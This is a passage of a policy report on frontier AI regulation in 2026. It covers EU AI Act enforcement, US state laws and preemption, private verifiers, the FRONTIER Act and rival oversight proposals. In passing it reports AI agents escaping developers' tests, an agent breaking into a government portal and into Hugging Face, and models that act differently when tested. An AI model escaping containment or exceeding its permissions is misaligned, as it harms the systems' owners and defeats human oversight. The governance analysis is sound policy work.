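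If the courts accept this reading, a developer will have a strong reason to keep its tests contained, since an escape could bring a large fine. But the authorities would still have no power over a test before it began. The developer could also argue that a model it never offered to anyone was never on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would cover earlier conduct, but it would narrow the research exemption.

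The table compares the laws against the five things a regulator needs, with a final row for internal deployment.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Broad: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and threats to rights | Narrow: catastrophic risk | Narrow: catastrophic risk | Narrow: catastrophic risk |
| Authority over developer | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, mostly for large developers | Yes, mostly for large developers | Yes, mostly for large developers |
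| Suitable power | Fines, corrections, restriction and recall | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Expertise and information | Can demand documents and test models | Developers' reports, with no routine check | Developers' reports and an office that developers pay for | Developers' reports, with yearly audits from 2028 |
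| Time to act | Can act before harm once a model is on the market | Incident reports within 15 days; no way to block a release | Incident reports within 72 hours; no way to block a release | Incident reports within 72 hours; no way to block a release |
| Internal deployment | Disputed | Plans and confidential summaries | Plans and confidential summaries | Plans, confidential summaries and audits |

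### Enforcement so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

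It is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the requests about training data, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the same number for all the requests combined. The Commission did not name the companies at first, but OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

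The Commission can send a request without having found a violation, and it can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. That would be a large change from May, when the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission a cybersecurity model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power to demand access.

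Since then the Commission has started building secure facilities for its own tests. It also added 38 people to the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. It won't be clear whether this is enough until the office completes an evaluation of a frontier model.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not until January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet used its power to restrict a model. Doing so could provoke a dispute with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

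New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not taken effect. California's record is hard for outsiders to judge because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on older, more general laws.

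### Can Washington override the states?

The American state laws could disappear before anyone learns how well they work. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A president cannot preempt state laws alone but can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them.

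President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and agencies to consider withholding grants, including some broadband funds, from states that kept them. Both Republicans and Democrats objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order could not block the states.

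The order has achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Justice Department set up its litigation team in January, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled by the spring, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal consumer law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such authority.

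Lawsuits may change a law even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department brought over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had other reasons to revisit the law.

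### Patchwork or common standard?

The administration and much of the industry say 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. In its March framework, the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

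Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a panel that some state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is much weaker against the frontier laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording, and their main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, while Levi and colleagues call the same laws part of a patchwork. The laws do differ, but a developer that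 reports within 72 hours and publishes a detailed framework will meet most of the requirements in all three states.

The states have also prepared for federal rules. Each law lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

More states could still pass their own frontier AI laws. Democrats will fully control six more state governments after the November elections, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce his bill on safety plans and incident reports. If several states wrote different rules for auditors, a developer might have to pay for several audits from which officials would learn little more than from one good audit.

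Defenders of the state laws reply that the alternative is no rules rather than one national rule. Alan Butler of EPIC argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that states act because Washington has not, and that their experiments show Congress what works. He also says there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. At the panel, Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states should handle matters such as fraud and deepfakes. On that view, a strong federal law could reasonably replace the state frontier laws, but repealing them first would leave a gap.

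Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws.

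By December 2026 no federal statute had displaced those laws, and the proposal had become more favourable to the states. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House alone, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Any new law will therefore need Republican votes.

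A federal minimum would also need someone to decide which state laws are weaker. Suppose Congress required an audit every six months but gave developers 15 days to report an incident. Illinois requires an audit only once a year but a report within 72 hours, so its law would be weaker on audits and stronger on reporting. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring a duty-by-duty comparison and naming the agency or court that makes it.

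## What roles could governments take, and who should do the checking?

Whether Congress or the states write the rules for frontier developers, they have to decide what powers to give officials. Officials might only collect reports, or they might be able to shut a model down. More intrusive powers can close more of the gaps, but officials need more expertise to use them well and can do more damage by using them badly.

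### From collecting reports to ordering a halt

The mildest option is to require developers to tell the government what they know. Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal in June, and it might have learned sooner if OpenAI had been required to report it. A small office can run such a system if its staff can pick out the important reports from hundreds of routine ones. But the staff will learn only what developers have noticed and written down.

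Officials who test models themselves depend less on the developer's account. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to run such tests. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without taking part in the testing. The department runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Testers can still miss dangers they did not think to look for, and storing several companies' weights in one place would create an attractive target for spies.

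Someone also has to decide what counts as safe enough. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. California's law, by contrast, leaves most of the content of safety standards to developers. Officials can't write a good standard without knowing which precautions work, and developers employ most of the people who know. The standard could therefore require little more than the largest companies already do.

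A government can also supervise a company continuously, as it does large banks. A supervisor based at Anthropic might have noticed that the company's reviewers were dismissing warnings about its training environments. Continuous supervision is probably the best way to see how a company uses its unreleased models, but it requires people who can argue with leading researchers as equals and are willing to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it.

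If the government cannot hire enough experts, it can authorise private verifiers to do the checking. It then needs fewer experts of its own, though still enough to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

Under licensing, a developer needs officials' approval before it trains or releases a model. This lets officials act before any harm occurs, which incident reports and lawsuits don't allow. But they may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an accident they permitted and may never hear of a useful product they delayed. They may also approve everything if they lack the confidence to refuse a large company.

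Ordering a developer to halt a model is a government's last resort, and it works only if the developer can comply. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Once a model's weights are published, though, an order to the developer cannot shut down the copies other people hold. A government without its own testers also has to rely on others' evidence when it decides whether to halt a model, as the Commerce Department apparently did when it acted on findings from Amazon's researchers.

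### Uses, models or companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They object to compute thresholds partly because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many larger frontier models, but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a model above the threshold invents a more efficient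 design, and the developer uses that design to train a more powerful model below the threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers the second model.

A legislature could use dangerous abilities as the trigger instead, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

A rule about a company's conduct can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal the idea behind a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have one model that is a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

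Wang and colleagues preferred to regulate uses and impacts. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users cannot detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. They also think rules on use can burden far more people. For example, under the 2025 Texas bill HB 1709, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm would help decide who saw the advertisement.

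A company could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting into several smaller ones. Courts and bank regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a split would be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. Rules that cover a company's conduct as a whole also let officials interfere in more of what it does, which will trouble anyone who shares the Cato Institute's fears.

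A developer's spending seems a good trigger for duties on security, internal use and incident reporting, because large developers can afford these duties and the duties do not depend on any one model. This trigger would not catch a cheap model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. Checks on DNA orders would be more useful against that danger.

### Principles first, detail later

A law could require developers to keep their models secure, or it could specify who may enter the server room. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly building up regulators' expertise. The law should probably become more detailed as people learn what works.

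Their advice assumes that the risks are changing fast, that safety methods are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions fit some duties better than others. Nobody yet knows the best way to detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, so a rule that required one method would soon be out of date. But a 72-hour deadline for reporting the theft of model weights does not depend on new science.

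Broad principles are also the hardest kind of law for a weak regulator to enforce. If a government adopts them but puts off hiring experts, developers will decide for themselves what the principles mean, much as they do under voluntary commitments.

### Private checkers with public authority

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market for regulation. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each company must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government takes away the licence of any regulator that gets poor results.

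For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and let private regulators work out how to meet it. This is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, because an excellent regulator and a useless one would have the same record. The government would need some other measure, such as planting known flaws in a test model and seeing which regulators find them.

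In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball instead proposes that developers could choose to seek certification from a government-authorised private body. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If the government revoked the body's authorisation for negligence, all the developers the body had certified would lose that protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a careless certifier. But a developer that does not fear such lawsuits would have little reason to seek certification.

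Supporters of private checking think it can keep up with the technology. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can pay higher salaries than a regulator and change a test without a public consultation. Who can dismiss them determines whether they use this freedom to make tests better or easier.

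### Why a FINRA for AI needs a statute

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The developers would fund the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

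FINRA has power over brokers because securities law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to join it. A firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar role over the futures industry's own regulator, so Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) seems to overstate when it says the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee such bodies. Both arrangements depend on statutes, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI.

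Without one, Hassabis's body would resemble FINRA mainly in how it was funded. A developer could withhold a model or ignore a bad result, and the body might hesitate to complain for fear of losing that developer's funding. FINRA has thousands of members and can afford to lose one. If six developers funded an AI body equally, losing one would cost it a sixth of its budget. SiliconANGLE reports that Hassabis also wants the private sector to supply most of the hardware and technical staff, so the body could depend on developers for those as well as for money.

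The proposal still has some value as a first step, because the body could start work before Congress passed a law and could develop tests that a later regulator might adopt.

### Verifiers who want to keep their clients

A verifier paid by developers serves both the public, which wants accurate reports, and the developers, who may simply want approval. If a month's delay would cost a developer $1.5 billion, it will care far more about how likely a verifier is to demand that delay than about whether the verifier charges $20 million or $30 million.

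Leniency pays for a verifier if

profit from keeping the client > increase in the chance of losing its licence × value of the licence.

Suppose a verifier makes $20 million in profit by keeping a client, and its licence is worth $150 million in future business. If a lenient report raises the chance of losing the licence by 5 percentage points, it costs the verifier $7.5 million on average, which is less than the profit from the client. If the government repeats enough assessments to raise the chance by 20 points instead, the average cost is $30 million and leniency is no longer profitable.

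An experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked might also help. Plants there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, while other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

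An AI law could copy the central fund and the random assignment. The rechecking is harder to copy because competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whereas competent inspectors measuring the same chimney should get similar readings.

### The FRONTIER Act as a worked design

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties at three levels, each adding to the one before.

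| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
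| Very large frontier | Has also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill therefore combines a model threshold with spending by the company and its affiliates, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. Counting spending brings in some companies that have spent heavily but sold little. But a research company that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay at the lowest level, because the higher levels also require revenue. The officials in charge can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if researchers learned to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law.

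#### What the verifier checks

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The verifier checks whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough, so it could object that one hacking test a year is too few. Verifiers must also examine risks from internal use. They must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result.

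Under the standard that verifiers apply, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if the developer skipped a cheap precaution that would have reduced that risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion, but the standard would not require it. British workplace law is stricter, because it makes employers reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. American officials could ask for more in their minimum requirements for frameworks, but that would not change the standard that verifiers apply.

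The developer must also tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier says whether the response is adequate. The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

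#### Keeping verifiers honest

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write rules on their independence. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. If a verifier approved models with inadequate safeguards, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were and whether there were enough of them.

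Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when a victim can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may persuade more firms to enter a market that insurers would consider alarming, but it gives verifiers little reason to be careful except the government's willingness to revoke their licences. Unlike Ball's proposal, the bill does not protect developers from lawsuits.

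There may be too few verifiers. The newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse on X, argues that a shortage of assessors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The risk is smaller than it sounds, since only very large developers need a licensed verifier, and their duty begins a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. But if there is only one verifier, the government could not revoke its licence without leaving developers unchecked.

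#### Reporting incidents

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill counts theft of weights and loss of control as critical incidents even if nobody has been hurt, which closes the largest gap in the state laws. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, but the deadline would not have changed much because OpenAI disclosed its role within about three days of finding the evidence. The deadline would matter more for incidents that developers prefer to keep quiet.

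The bill does not define "loss of control", so the term might cover nearly every agent that exceeds its permissions or only one that nobody can stop. Reports would go to the federal government and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, but the bill does not require anyone to tell a foreign victim such as the Australian government.

A breach of the reporting duties could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued. The maximum for a full year would be $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion a year in sales.

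#### Stopping a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by roughly the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision. The developer gets a chance to respond first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect, for at most 45 days.
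3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

Every order must include the steps the developer has to take to get it lifted, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

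Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Even with them, an order could do commercial damage before a judge examined the evidence, because a court generally could not review it during the provisional stage. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might avoid that limit by giving a different reason. Howard Lutnick's June letter, for example, cited foreign military intelligence.

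The power would not cover every serious incident either. The Hugging Face attack fell far below the thresholds for casualties and damage, so officials could not have used the power to halt OpenAI's tests unless they could show that something much worse was coming.

#### Who would run it?

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving technical detail to verifiers who can adapt. But the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, on verifiers, and on which changes to a model require a new report. That last rule is the kind of definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid. The bill also creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. The bill charges developers a fee only for the cost of registration.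 New York's law is better on funding, because large developers will pay for the office that supervises them.

### Rival federal proposals

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model under the bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to be similar in scale to that required by the FRONTIER Act, but it would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department instead of applying for a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

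Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since the Commerce Department had shut down its best product four months earlier without asking a judge. Even so, a judge would be a check on political abuse, and courts can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is clear. But the evidence often won't be clear, and a judge with no technical staff may have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's.

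The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research costs exceed $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). It would therefore cover a company with high research costs and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act's higher levels would miss.

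Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for an expert agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Coin Insider reports that outside auditors would test powerful models for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's later draft would give the government less power.

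A public agency can have the same problem as a private verifier if it relies on the judgments of the company it regulates. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the agency had not properly overseen this work, and Congress tightened the rules.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
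|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A body funded by developers | Nobody at first, because taking part is voluntary |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | The law bars release by a developer that refuses testing |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court |
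| Amodei's FAA model | Outside auditors under a federal agency | The agency |

Congress may combine parts of several designs. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues report. Representative Sam Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Disclosure and outside audits could probably pass first. Deciding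 who sets the standard and who can order a company to stop is harder.

### Dividing the work with sector regulators

A central body could test a frontier model once and share the results with every sector regulator that needed them. The bank supervisor could then focus on whether a mortgage assistant quotes the right rate, and the Food and Drug Administration on whether a diagnostic tool misses strokes. Sector regulators should also share information with the central body. If a bank and a hospital report similar odd behaviour in the same week, only the central body is likely to notice that both use the same model.

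The law would have to settle who decides when the central body and a sector regulator disagree. One reasonable arrangement would let the central body set conditions for developing and releasing a model, and let each sector regulator impose stricter conditions on its use in that sector. A model could then be on general sale but barred from prescribing drugs. Developers and deployers would both have duties, which would reduce the risk, found in Laufer and colleagues' model, that a developer does less safety work when only its customers face a rule.

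Sector regulators might rely too much on the central body's tests. A model that is unlikely to help a terrorist may still be bad at reading brain scans, so the central body should say plainly what it has not tested.

Governments may need a separate body to investigate AI accidents. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, without having to criticise its own decisions. An AI regulator that had approved a developer's safeguards would have a conflict of interest in investigating why they failed.

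### Constitutional limits on licensing

Requiring a licence to release a model could conflict with the First Amendment, because courts strongly disfavour laws that require official permission before someone speaks. It is unclear how far this protection extends to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case for protecting the publication of a model's weights may be stronger, since courts have protected the publication of encryption software. Rules about guarding weights from theft or containing dangerous tests restrict much less expression than rules about publication, so they should be easier to defend.

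If a court did treat release as speech, the procedure for restricting it would matter a lot. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get a prompt ruling from a court. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements best because a judge decides first. The FRONTIER Act sets strict deadlines and puts the burden on the government, but it delays ordinary court review until the final order. A developer can argue at any time that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer that accepts the power could go straight to court to argue that officials had used it to punish the company's opinions.

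Courts can limit even a duty to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer might make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. It would have a weaker case against reporting a fact, such as the date someone stole its model weights.

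Private verifiers raise a different problem, because the government may not hand its final authority to a private body. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A year later the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, partly because a federal agency keeps control of it. The FRONTIER Act probably satisfies this rule, since verifiers only assess and report while the Commerce Secretary decides whether to stop a model. If Hassabis's body were given the power to block a release, Congress would probably have to let a federal agency review the body's decision before it took effect.
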